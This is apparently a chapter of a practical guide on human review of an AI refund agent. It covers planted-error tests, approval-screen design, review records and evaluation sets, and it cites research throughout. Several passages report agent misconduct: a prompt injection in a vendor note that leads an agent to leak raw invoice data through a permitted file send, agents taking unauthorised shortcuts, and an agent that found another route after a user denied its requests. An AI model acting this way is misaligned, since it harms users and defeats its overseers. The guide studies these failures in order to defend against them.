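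The reviews cost only €276, but the test takes about 18 weeks if the retailer plants five errors a week among 100 real proposals. Planting 20 a week would finish it in under five weeks, but would raise the share of bad proposals in the queue from 2% to about 18%. Reviewers who keep finding errors may start looking harder, which would make the measured catch rate too high. Even five a week raises the share to nearly 7%, so the retailer should treat its result as somewhat optimistic.

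The planted errors should resemble the agent's real ones. The retailer can copy past mistakes, such as a full refund for half an order, a second refund for the same parcel or a reply that promises too much, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. Planting €50,000 refunds would mostly test whether reviewers notice absurd amounts. Ninety-two errors are enough to estimate one overall catch rate. Split evenly among four types, they give a margin of error of about 20 percentage points for each type. Ranking individual reviewers would take far more errors.

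The payment service must identify each planted proposal and block its payment and reply, even after a reviewer approves it. The mark that identifies a planted proposal must not appear on the reviewer's screen. The log should record how many requests the reviewer had already answered that day, so the retailer can see whether detection falls over a session as it did among Anthropic's testers. The retailer should also check a sample of rejected real refunds, since a reviewer can stop every planted error by rejecting everything.

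Mitchell and colleagues recommend planted errors but warn that they are a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers may reuse the results to judge performance. Reviewers who expect punishment may learn to spot the tests instead of real errors, or reject good refunds to be safe. The retailer should tell reviewers that it plants errors, though not when, and reveal each one after the decision. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses a planted error could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

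The retailer can run the same planted errors through any screener it is considering and fill in the four-way table from Anthropic's study with its own numbers. The count of errors that only the reviewers stop shows what human approval would still add after the screener.

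## What to show the reviewer

If reviewers catch few of the planted errors, the retailer can try changing what it shows them. A typical approval prompt describes only the agent's next step, but some harm isn't visible in any single step.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note containing malicious instructions and copies raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send that file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is ordinary. A reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it, but approving it would send the auditor the raw invoice data that the user wanted to withhold.

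Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative violation because a reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself.

Agents also exceed their authority without an attacker, but they could often avoid it. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built 648 test cases that each offered a permitted route and a tempting unauthorised shortcut. Agents sometimes took the shortcut, although in 86% of the tasks at least one run succeeded without it.

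### Four screens compared

Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, 20 per screen. Each volunteer judged 12 proposals, half of which broke the user's instructions, for a total of 960 decisions across the study. The tasks involved email and calendars, shared documents, and procurement, and each had up to 12 steps.

| Screen | What it showed | Bad proposals approved | Good proposals approved | Median time |
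|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details | Also the precise arguments, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | Also the user's original instruction and all earlier steps in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Organised evidence | The same facts as the full log, arranged around the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

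Exact details helped reviewers, but knowing what an agent will do isn't enough to judge whether it should. People who had the details still approved 43.3% of the bad proposals. In Yan's simulated day, every prompt also gave the data, recipient or amount in plain language, yet about a third of the people who answered every prompt let the agent buy a $25 airport lounge pass that nobody had requested.

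With the extra evidence on the organised screen, people took twice as long to decide (by median) as with the plain prompt, their self-rated workload rose from 27.3 to 43.0 on a standard questionnaire, and they refused more good proposals.

The trade-off would still be worthwhile for the retailer. If its reviewers performed like the volunteers, the gate on medium refunds would lose about €0.20 per refund with the plain prompt and save about €1.70 with the organised screen, before counting the extra 17 seconds. The retailer's reviewers would probably catch fewer errors than the volunteers with either screen, because bad proposals are much rarer at the retailer.

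### Why the last improvement is uncertain

The full log and the organised screen contained the same facts, so comparing them isolates the effect of the arrangement. Volunteers approved 39 of 120 bad proposals with the log and 29 of 120 with the organised screen. After adjusting for the type of task, its length and the order of the trials, Hossain and colleagues estimate a difference of −7.9 percentage points (95% interval −19.7 to 3.8). The organised screen may therefore have prevented many bad approvals or caused a few.

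The interval is wide because only 20 people used each screen. One careless volunteer could add six bad approvals to a screen's total, so 120 decisions from 20 people are weaker evidence than 120 decisions from 120 people. The researchers also hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and they describe it as exploratory. The evidence that the organised screen saved about five seconds per decision is somewhat better.

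The 22.5-point drop between the plain prompt and the full log is much harder to attribute to chance. A firm that can't build the organised screen should therefore at least show the original instruction and the history.

Reorganising the facts made no difference for violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Volunteers approved seven of 30 with each screen. The sample is small, but Hossain and colleagues offer a plausible explanation, which is that one sentence may be too short to explain how data passed through several files. They suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation for such cases.

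Reviewers can't detect some violations if they see only one case at a time. Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, describe a scheduling assistant that may reveal which times are free but not why the others are busy. If it offers different times depending on whether a busy slot is a confidential interview, it leaks the reason, though each offer looks harmless. They prove that a checker can't detect such leaks if it examines one run at a time and never raises a false alarm. Nine language models approved nearly all the individual actions, but flagged the problem when they saw two runs together.

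The retailer would have the same difficulty if its agent offered smaller goodwill payments to customers with foreign-sounding names. Each payment could look reasonable to a reviewer who saw it alone. Someone would have to compare similar cases to notice the difference, which is easier in an audit than at an approval gate.

### Writing the request for a large refund

Hossain and colleagues based the organised screen on four principles:

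- Quote the user's original restriction word for word, so the reviewer doesn't rely on memory.
- Show the exact action that will run, and check again if it changes.
- State the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones in a single statement.
- Link every claim to the record behind it, and show missing evidence as missing.

Suppose a customer buys a dining set for €5,000 and several chairs arrive scratched. Staff make three payments of €400 on the understanding that the customer will keep the chairs. The customer then returns the whole set, and the agent proposes a full refund. The payment service doesn't block the refund, because staff recorded the earlier payments as goodwill rather than as refunds on this order.

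A poor request would look like this:

> Refund €5,000? The customer has returned the order in time and qualifies for a full refund under our policy. Approve / Deny

Every detail in it may be true, but it gives the reviewer no reason to look further. A better request would contain the following.

| Part of the request | What the reviewer sees |
|---|---|
| Effect | The customer paid €5,000 and has already received €1,200 for scratched chairs in this set. This payment would bring the total returned to €6,200. |
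| Rule | "Refund the price paid, less any compensation already given for the same goods." |
| Exact action | Pay €5,000 to the original card and send the attached reply. |
| Evidence | Links to the order, the three payments, the staff notes and the warehouse record |
| Not confirmed | The warehouse has received six boxes but opened only four. |
| Can it be undone? | Not by the retailer. The customer would have to send the money back. |
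| Choices | Approve; change the amount or reply; hold until the warehouse finishes; reject this proposal; reject any refund on this order |

The reviewer can now read the staff notes and change €5,000 to €3,800, or wait for the last two boxes. The effect line shows the total without labelling it an overpayment. Hossain and colleagues also left verdicts off their screen, so that the reviewer would compare the effect with the restriction. When a fixed rule can decide the case, the payment service should block the refund without asking the reviewer.

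The retailer's software should write the effect line from its own records, since the agent may have missed the earlier payments too. In the study's design, a separate monitor records the agent's actual tool calls. It treats each new file as derived from everything the agent read to create it, so report.csv stays linked to the raw invoice rows. This can cause unnecessary warnings, because the agent may have used only part of what it read.

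In a test on 120 violations, the monitor detected 107, missed seven and reported insufficient evidence for six. It also raised five false alerts in 120 harmless cases. When the researchers removed some of the records, it detected 64% of cumulative violations, down from 86%. At the retailer, goodwill payments that the telephone team recorded in its own spreadsheet would be missing from the effect line. If the software can't search a source that might matter, the "not confirmed" line should list that source.

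### Showing effects and ways to undo them

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* documents real cases of approval prompts that don't show what the action will do. Of its 290 reports, 31 involved an uninformative prompt. In one, a user asked the agent to change one word in a file, and the prompt displayed a long line of shell code and offered to stop asking about that kind of edit.

The study's remedy resembles Railway's list of pending changes. The agent works on a held version of the files, and the user then accepts or rejects its edits, deletions and renames. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, agents using this system noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes stayed on hold for the user to reject. A firm could handle edits to customer records this way. It can't make a trial payment to a customer's card, but it can calculate the totals before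 and after a payment, as in the effect line.

Of the reports that made clear whether the user could recover, 40% described at least some permanent loss. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts state whether and how an action can be rolled back, because practitioners already consider this when they decide. For instance, 69% of their survey respondents were less likely to allow deletions, and one interviewee relied on backups to recover from mistakes.

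A bare "yes" on the undo line could mislead. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, rated 536 software tools on how far an agent's actions can be reversed. Their draft ratings disagreed with the tools' own labels for 118 of the 481 tools they could compare. This is a reason to check a label before copying it into the request, though it doesn't show which rating was right. Their experiments with files and databases showed that recovery depends on whether the software saved the earlier state and on what has changed since, so a more useful answer is "Yes, from last night's backup, but today's orders would be lost."

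The order of the lines matters because many people won't read them all. Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners about permissions. Of the 107 who answered, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About a quarter focus on the command or title. The researchers conclude that tools should make the important parts easier to find instead of just showing more.

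This advice seems to conflict with the approval study, where showing volunteers more information produced most of the improvement. But the volunteers made only 12 decisions in about 20 minutes, while a practitioner may face prompts all day. The retailer can accommodate both by showing the effect first and linking to the full log.

Salerno and colleagues also point out that "deny" is ambiguous. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and found another way to continue. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. This is why the refund request separates rejecting the current proposal from rejecting any refund on the order.

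### Clearer screens and false confidence

A clearer screen can make reviewers more confident without making them much more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) redesigned the trace, or record of steps, of a web-browsing agent that answers questions. The new version listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence, and marked each requirement with a green tick, a yellow question mark or a red cross.

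Twelve employees of a large technology company tried both versions. When they correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new version and 271 with the old. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77.1% and 72.9%. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.82 out of 7 with the new version and 3.64 with the old. With so few people, the true increase in confidence could be anywhere from negligible to very large.

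The green ticks may have contributed, because the researchers marked a requirement as met whenever the agent's record showed it as met, even if the record was wrong. In their earlier test of three designs, participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's process looked reasonable. They caught 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the process and 65% with a list of requirements and assumptions, although the tasks differed between designs. Participants also valued seeing what the agent had failed to find, which supports including a "not confirmed" line.

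*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found similar overconfidence among 36 people working with a coding agent. In 71 tasks, the agent's code had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and the instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants failed to fix the defect in 43 of these tasks, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. A green "all checks passed" message on a refund request could make reviewers overconfident too, so the request should list what the software checked, such as the card number and the order price.

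Hossain and colleagues warn that a confident but wrong summary could cause the automation bias their screen is meant to reduce, but they haven't tested this. The retailer could test it by planting a few requests whose effect line omits an earlier payment that the linked records show. If reviewers approve most of them, they are relying on the effect line alone, and the gate depends on the software writing that line correctly.

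## Recording and sorting reviewers' edits

The retailer knows the right answer in advance when it plants an error, but with a real refund it has to work out afterwards whether the agent or the reviewer was right, and why the reviewer made any changes.

### What goes into a review record

*Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" doesn't identify the exact item Alice approved or the policy version that applied. A fuller record of the lamp refund might look like this.

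| Field | Entry for the lamp refund | Why the retailer needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Request 48213, version 2 | To connect the record to the payment, the reply and any complaint |
| Inputs at decision time | Copies of the customer's message, the order (two lamps at €200 each) and version 7 of the returns policy | To judge the agent by what it could have known |
| Software | Version of the model; version 31 of its instructions | To see whether a later version repeats the error |
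| Proposal | Pay €400. "We have refunded €400 for your lamps." | To keep the error itself |
| Final version | Pay €200. "We have refunded €200 for the lamp you are returning." | To have a corrected answer |
| Decision and reason | Edited, then approved: "Only one lamp is coming back." | To tell a wrong amount from, say, a wrong tone |
| Reviewer | Employee 17, refunds team; 23rd request of the day | To check authority and look for fatigue |
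| Evidence the reviewer opened | The message and the order | To see whether the reviewer knew more than the agent |
| Time spent | Opened 14:02, decided 14:06 | To find decisions too quick to be reviews |
| Later outcome | Day 9: the warehouse finds one lamp | To check the reviewer |

The inputs have to be copies because the originals change. By the next morning, the live order shows a €200 refund, so a new model tested on it would see the answer. The returns policy may change too, and then nobody could tell whether the agent broke the old rule or followed it. *No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes a system that stores each call's input, the result of every rule, the policy version and a unique identifier.

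The agent's inputs and the reviewer's evidence need separate fields. A reviewer may base an edit on a staff note or a conversation with a colleague that wasn't in the agent's inputs, and such an edit doesn't show that the agent overlooked anything. *ANASSA* (2026), a design for agents that work with maps and location data, also includes the evidence viewed in its approval record, along with the approver's role.

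Some decisions need more than one reason. In a sample record from *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026), software identifies a faulty sensor as the cause of an equipment problem. The reviewer rejects one argument because it doesn't apply to that serial number, adds a note that replacing the sensor didn't help, and then authorises a different diagnosis. The record includes a separate reason for each step and marks the decision's precedent status as pending. The retailer could also keep the lamp refund's precedent status pending until the parcel arrives, so that nobody uses €200 as the correct answer too early.

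Time spent on a review is informative mainly when it is short, because a reviewer may have left a request open for 20 minutes while away.

The payment service, not the agent, should write the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents often record their own approvals, which leaves an auditor with only the agent's account of its own conduct. The record contains customers' messages and details of employees' work, so the retailer also has to settle questions of consent and confidentiality before reusing it. A later section covers these questions.

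### Comparing the signals

| Signal | What the retailer learns | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | The reviewer let the proposal through | The reviewer may not have read it |
| Rejection | The reviewer objected to something | It contains no right answer, and the objection may be mistaken |
| Edit | The reviewer preferred a specific alternative | It may depend on taste, or on facts the agent never had |
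| Rating or comparison | Someone liked one draft better | Both drafts may be wrong |
| Later reversal | Someone found a problem after the payment | It comes late, and many errors never lead to one |
| Persistence | The change stayed in place | Perhaps nobody looked at it again |

At the rates assumed earlier, rejections would be poor evidence that the agent was wrong. Reviewers would stop about 1.2 bad refunds and 4.9 good ones out of the 100 they review each week. About 80% of their rejections would therefore be mistakes, and a retailer that counted each one as an agent error would estimate the agent's error rate at 6% instead of 2%.

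Approvals would be right just over 99% of the time, but the agent is right 98% of the time without any review. An approval therefore adds little information, and the 0.8 bad refunds approved each week look the same as the good ones in the log.

Ratings depend on how the firm collects them. Zhao and colleagues measured an agreement score of 0.83 between the choices Airbnb staff made between two drafts during normal work and what the staff actually sent, compared with 0.64 for labels made separately in spreadsheets. For scores of document relevance, the figures were 0.92 and 0.44. It may have helped that staff were labelling cases they had handled themselves. Speed probably wasn't the reason, since delay hardly affected these labels in the second Airbnb trial.

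Researchers disagree about how much a model can learn from users' comments. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, took feedback from ordinary chat logs. Using what users said, as well as whether they were pleased, improved a model's answers to short questions but not to longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, attribute part of such disappointing results to the AI models that grade the answers. In cases with a known right answer, models given the feedback fixed the problem significantly more often, but AI judges frequently rated the worse answer higher. A model that grades reviewers' edits for a retailer could make the same mistake, so the retailer should give it the reviewer's reason and, once it is known, the outcome.

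Later reversals are biased towards underpayments, because customers are probably much more likely to report a refund that is €200 too small than one that is €200 too large. If the retailer relied on complaints, its agent would appear to underpay far more often than it overpays. The warehouse record does not have this bias, but it covers only refunds that involve a returned parcel.

Whether a change persists matters most for records, standard texts and code, which somebody can change again later. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) show how much measurements of persistence can depend on the method. They measured how soon after acceptance somebody modified 854,139 lines of code in 215 projects. When they treated every line as independent, they found in 15 of 22 versions of the analysis that code from Devin, an autonomous coding agent, was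 modified sooner than human code. When they allowed for lines in the same project changing together, they found this in only three. Code from agents that people supervise more closely, mostly GitHub Copilot, tended to last longer than human code, and the choice of method affected the size of the difference but hardly ever its direction.

The retailer would face the same problem if a manager replaced a standard paragraph that reviewers had added to 30 replies. The manager would have made a single judgement about that paragraph, so the change shouldn't be counted as 30 failed edits.

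### Drafts that nobody edits

A reviewer may leave a draft alone because it is correct, because it is good enough, or because they didn't read it. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of these erroneous drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. According to Medical Economics, all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error.

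Depending on the error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it adequately. Only seven to nine sent the draft unedited, so several must have edited it and still left the error in. An edit to one sentence is therefore no evidence that the reviewer checked the others. If a refund reviewer corrects a customer's name but leaves the €400 refund unchanged, the retailer shouldn't treat that amount as confirmed.

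There is less direct evidence of a similar pattern in real clinics. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at the University of California, Davis, where software listened to consultations and drafted the notes. Physicians left 143 of 960 drafts (14.9%) unedited. In a separate assessment of 356 drafts, they found an error that could cause serious harm in 19 (5.3%). The pilot doesn't show how many of the unedited drafts contained such an error, but it gives clinics good reason not to assume there were none.

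The amount of editing also varies by person, with the average share of words changed ranging from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. Ear, nose and throat specialists changed a median of 34.4% of the words, compared with 8.3% in family practice, yet they reported no problems in any of the 26 drafts they rated. The samples are small, and the rated drafts weren't necessarily the ones with editing figures, but heavy editing seems to have had little to do with errors in that group. Taylor and colleagues suggest tracking how many notes are heavily edited or left alone, since changes over time may mean physicians have become more or less vigilant. The retailer could likewise compare each reviewer's edits with that person's earlier ones.

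### Measuring the size of an edit

The usual measure of how much somebody changed a text is edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance. It is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into the other. To compare texts of different lengths, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* converts it to a percentage:

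percentage edited = 100 × edit distance / characters in the longer text

The measure is cheap to compute and needs no human judgement, but it takes no account of what the characters mean.

| Edit to a reply | Edit distance | What the edit changes |
|---|---|---|
| "€400" becomes "€200" | 1 | The amount the customer expects |
| "5 days" becomes "14 days" | 2 | The date by which the retailer has promised to act |
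| Adding "Thank you for your patience." | 29, counting the space before it | The tone |

In a 600-character reply, the new deadline changes 0.3% of the text and the polite sentence changes nearly 5%. A reviewer who rewrites the whole reply in a warmer tone could change more than 50% without altering any facts. If the retailer ranked edits by edit distance and read only the largest, it would spend its time on tone and miss the lamp correction.

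*What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* makes a related objection to automatic similarity scores, which typically give one total per note without showing what content changed. Seegmiller (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment for Patient Message Response Drafting*, proposes measuring clinicians' editing load by the content and themes they have to change. For refunds, it is simpler to compare amounts, dates, card numbers and promises separately from the rest of the text, and flag any difference in them, however small. Edit distance remains a reasonable rough measure of typing effort. Some researchers also use it as a training reward, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) describes, and the same weakness would matter more there.

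### Atomic and grounded edits

A record of what a reviewer changed doesn't show why they changed it. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, interviewed 30 clinicians who used Abridge, a commercial tool that drafts notes from recorded consultations. Several add words such as "possibly" or "likely" to the drafts. One did so because the AI had turned a tentative remark into a firm diagnosis. Another writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of "it's not lupus" as legal protection in case the diagnosis changes. The two edits look alike, but only the first corrects a model error. Of the 30 clinicians, 17 mentioned protecting the accuracy of the record and 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidentiary reasons.

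*Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to separate such cases. The method starts by splitting each revision into atomic edits, where an atomic edit is the smallest change to a draft that has a single reason. The lamp reviewer changed the payment and a sentence in the reply for the same reason, so the two changes form one atomic edit. If the reviewer had also replaced "Dear" with "Hi", that would be a second atomic edit.

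They then classify each atomic edit on three axes:

- Clinical or non-clinical: whether it changes medical content, or only format and style. Clinical edits include correcting a fact, adding an omission, cutting inessential detail, being more specific, and expressing more or less certainty.
- Grounded or ungrounded: whether the information given to the model can explain the edit. This axis applies only to clinical edits.
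- General or personal: whether most clinicians would make the same edit, or whether it reflects one clinician's preferences.

An ungrounded edit can be correct. For example, a doctor may add a laboratory result that arrived after the model wrote its draft. The addition improves the note, but the model couldn't have produced it from the information it had.

The researchers looked for such edits in 30,000 anonymised consultations from 2023 to 2026, covering more than 50 specialties in the United States. A language model flagged 57% of the edited notes as containing at least one. One of the authors then checked 20 notes and confirmed 80% of the flags, so the researchers estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained such an edit (0.57 × 0.80 = 0.456).

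Only 20 notes were checked, so the confirmed share could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which would put the estimate between about 33% and 52%. The estimate also leaves out notes whose ungrounded edits the tagger missed, so the real figure could be higher. Even with this uncertainty, ungrounded edits were clearly common.

Five of the six authors list Abridge, a company in this market, as an affiliation, and the two lead authors did the work as interns there. The sixth, Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University, thanks Abridge among his laboratory's funders. The 30,000 consultations are proprietary, so outsiders can't check the 45% estimate. A company that holds many edits also benefits from a method that makes them useful for training, although the main result is a warning against using them carelessly.

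### Training on raw and filtered edits

The researchers couldn't publish the real edits, so they built a test set from MIMIC-III, a public database of hospital records. They started with 5,821 hospital stays and left out those whose notes were too long for a given model. Three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, each used the earlier notes from a patient's stay to draft the part of the discharge summary that describes it. GPT-5.5 then edited each draft to match the summary a clinician had written, first in content and then in style. The edits are simulated, but the facts they add come from clinicians' summaries. Nurse practitioners checked 25 edits and considered all of them reasonable.

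The researchers trained each model on the edited summaries, then again after undoing every edit their tagger had marked as ungrounded. These are the results for two of the models.

| Model and training | Overlap with the clinician's summary (0 to 1) | Claims that the notes don't support | Accuracy score (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no extra training | 0.230 | 13.6% | 2.32 |
| Gemma, raw edits | 0.359 | 20.1% | 2.14 |
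| Gemma, ungrounded edits removed | 0.355 | 12.4% | 3.16 |
| Qwen, no extra training | 0.253 | 10.0% | 3.39 |
| Qwen, raw edits | 0.380 | 24.7% | 1.94 |
| Qwen, ungrounded edits removed | 0.371 | 12.0% | 3.32 |

Training on the raw edits made the summaries much more like the clinicians', but about a quarter of Qwen's claims now had no support in the notes. Similarly, Llama's overlap with the clinicians' summaries rose from 0.290 to 0.363, while its accuracy score fell from 2.92 to 1.95. A hospital that measured only overlap would have concluded that all three models had improved.

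Removing the ungrounded edits kept nearly all the gain in overlap and undid most or all of the damage. Qwen's accuracy score rose as the researchers removed more of these edits from its training data, from 1.94 with none removed to 2.40 with half and 3.32 with all, while the overlap barely changed. Even an imperfect filter is therefore worth using. However, the overlap was likely to hold up anyway, because the researchers had deleted unsupported details from the clinicians' summaries before measuring it, so a model could not raise its overlap by guessing them.

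Nurse practitioners then compared summaries of 10 hospital stays without knowing which model had written them. In eight cases, they judged the models trained on raw edits less faithful to the notes than the untrained models. When the training data excluded ungrounded edits, they judged the trained models at least as faithful as the untrained ones in nine cases.

Removing personal edits as well gave mixed results. In the same comparison, the models trained this way were more faithful than the untrained ones in five cases but less faithful in four, and Qwen and Llama gained less overlap. Tagging errors may partly explain this. The tagger agreed with experts on 75% to 80% of the grounded-or-ungrounded labels, but on only 13 of 25 general-or-personal labels, which is close to chance. The experts were unanimous on only 16 of those 25.

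The filter's results also depend on the model that runs it. When Claude Opus 4.8 ran the filter instead of GPT-5.5, Qwen's accuracy score recovered only to 2.85. MIMIC-III may also lack some notes that the clinicians had at the time, which would make some well-founded edits look ungrounded.

These results come from simulated edits, small models and one type of hospital document, so the percentages won't transfer to refunds. But training a model on correct answers that depend on information it can't see probably rewards guessing there too.

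### Sorting the retailer's edits

A business has to decide what to fix, as well as what is grounded or ungrounded. The retailer can sort its edits and rejections into five groups by cause.

| Cause | Example | What it should trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Model error | The message mentions one lamp; the reviewer changes €400 to €200 | Save the case as a candidate for testing, and look for the same error among small refunds |
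| Missing information | Telephone staff have already paid €100; the reviewer changes €400 to €300 | Connect their records to the agent |
| Changed policy | A €15 return fee began on Monday, but the agent read Friday's policy; €400 becomes €385 | Update the agent's copy and recheck all pending proposals |
| Personal taste | "Dear" becomes "Hi" | Usually nothing |
| Reviewer error | Both lamps come back, but the reviewer has cut €400 to €200 | Pay the customer the other €200 and correct the record |

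After splitting a revision into atomic edits, whoever sorts them can ask four questions in this order:

1. Was the edit right, according to the policy in force and the later outcome? If not, it is a reviewer error.
2. Does it change an amount, a fact, a promise or anything else that a rule covers? If not, it is personal taste.
3. Did the agent have the current policy? If not, and the edit follows from the new version, the cause is a changed policy.
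4. Did the agent's stored inputs contain what it needed? If they did, it is a model error. If they didn't, the cause is missing information.

The first question has to come before the others because the others apply only if the reviewer was right. It may also take the longest to answer. The retailer can't sort the lamp refund for certain until the warehouse opens the parcel on day nine, so it should give the refund a provisional label and confirm the label then.

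The fourth question is much easier to answer with the reviewer's help. An analyst who reads the record a week later can see that €100 is missing from the refund but may not know about the telephone call. As the Airbnb trial suggested, the time to ask is during the case, so the approval screen could display "Did you use anything the agent couldn't see?" whenever a reviewer changes an amount. The rest of the sorting can be done later.

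Edits made because the agent lacked information need the most care. If the retailer trained its agent on the €300 refund without connecting the telephone team's records, the agent might learn to deduct payments that never happened. Until those records are connected, the agent should ask staff about earlier payments in that case, and the retailer can store that question as the correct response instead of €300. The missing records probably affect other refunds too, including the small ones that nobody reviews before payment.

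*Editing with AI* studied nine eye doctors who answered 144 questions about cataract surgery. It found that adapting generic AI answers to Indian practices and patients' expectations was a dominant form of editing. Some of that local context could have gone into the model's instructions so that the doctors did not have to add it each time.

A changed policy is a special case of missing information, but it also affects old records. After the change, a €400 refund that was correct on Friday is €15 too high on Monday. The retailer shouldn't relabel Friday's approval as a mistake. It should keep the policy version with each record and stop using records from the old policy as examples of current practice.

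The agent should ignore a stylistic preference that only one reviewer has, such as "Hi" as a greeting. If nearly all reviewers make the same change, the retailer can add it to a written style guide that the agent reads, which is cheaper than training and easier to reverse. Some edits that look stylistic, such as replacing "you will receive" with "you should receive", also have a legal purpose, so reviewers need a way to flag them.

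The retailer should also find out why a reviewer made an error, because tiredness, a misread screen and not knowing the rule each call for a different remedy. The way reviewers make edits can also cause errors. In *Editing with AI*, doctors had less work when they told the model what to change instead of typing the change themselves, but the text ended up with more errors. If the retailer lets reviewers edit this way, it should store both the instruction and the result, and show the reviewer the new version before asking for approval.

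The labels also improve the earlier cost calculation. Model errors, missing information and outdated policies all count towards p, the probability that a proposal is bad, because the retailer loses the money whatever the cause. Wrongly stopped refunds count towards f, the share of good proposals that reviewers stop, and matters of taste count towards neither.

At the assumed rates, reviewers stop or correct about six refunds a week, or 320 a year, not counting changes of tone. One person can sort those by hand. A support centre with thousands of edits a week would need a model, and should avoid simple keyword rules. When Rahman and colleagues classified why programmers had modified code, language models agreed with human labels about as well as two people agreed with each other, with scores of 0.69 to 0.72 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Keyword rules scored 0.38, and were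 the only method to suggest that people modified Devin's code for different reasons than human code. Before relying on a model, the centre should have two people sort the same few hundred edits, then compare the model's labels with theirs separately for each cause.

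## Building evaluation sets from approvals, edits and rejections

Once the retailer has sorted its edits, it knows which mistakes the agent made last month, but not whether the next version will repeat them. To find out, it needs to run every new version on an evaluation set, which is a fixed collection of cases with agreed grading.

### Known failures and ordinary cases

A regression set contains cases like the lamp refund and checks that known failures stay fixed. A good agent should pass nearly all of them. A representative sample estimates how often the agent makes errors in ordinary work, so it must be drawn at random from all refunds, most of which are unremarkable.

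A model's score on test cases built from failures is a poor guide to its performance on ordinary work. For *TraceDance*, Min, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built 4,125 test cases from recordings of agents at work, each starting just before the original agent did something wrong. Nine leading models responded acceptably in only 26.7% of the cases. Because every case came from a failure, this figure doesn't measure how often the models get ordinary work right.

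Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start, which a retailer could collect within a few months. It also warns against testing only one side of a behaviour. If every case in the set were an overpayment like the lamp refund, an agent that halved all refunds might score very well. The retailer therefore also needs cases where both lamps come back and €400 is the right refund. The system described in *Pioneer Agent* (2026), which retrains small models in production, adds 30 to 100 passing cases for every 100 failures, spread across the types of case the model already handles.

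### Turning a record into a test case

Edits that the retailer has classified as model errors are the obvious records to include in an evaluation set. Cases where the agent lacked information are usable only if it could still have responded well, for example by asking staff. Approvals that a later outcome has confirmed provide cases the agent should keep getting right.

The test case should recreate what the agent knew when it made the decision. The new version of the agent should receive the customer's message, the order as it stood before the refund, and version 7 of the returns policy. It must not receive the reviewer's edit or the warehouse's finding. Min and colleagues cut each recording just before the bad decision and removed the original model's reasoning, which could mislead the model under test. They kept a case only if the remaining material was enough to choose a good response.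 At this stage, the retailer's software should also replace names and card numbers but preserve details that affect the answer, such as whether two card numbers match.

**A second person should confirm the label**, working out the refund before seeing the first reviewer's figure. Anthropic's standard for a good task is that two experts would independently reach the same verdict. If the two reviewers disagree about the lamps, the returns policy may be unclear, and the retailer should clarify it before testing anyone on it. In *TraceDance*, software and AI models picked the cases. Two people then checked a sample of 100 and both confirmed the fault in 84, which left about one in six in doubt.

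The evaluation set needs **written grading criteria** that specify what a correct response must contain and what it may vary. The next part works through them for the lamps.

If 40 customers write about the same faulty lamp, the retailer should put only two or three of those cases in the regression set, choosing ones that differ in some useful way. Including all 40 would make one error look like 40. *From High Recall to High Utility* (Viswanathan, Rossello and colleagues, 2026) describes a Cisco system that extracts customers' goals from business records. The system merges exact duplicates but keeps the link to every source, so people can still see how often each one came up. In the representative sample, however, the retailer should keep every case it drew, because deleting repeats would understate a common problem.

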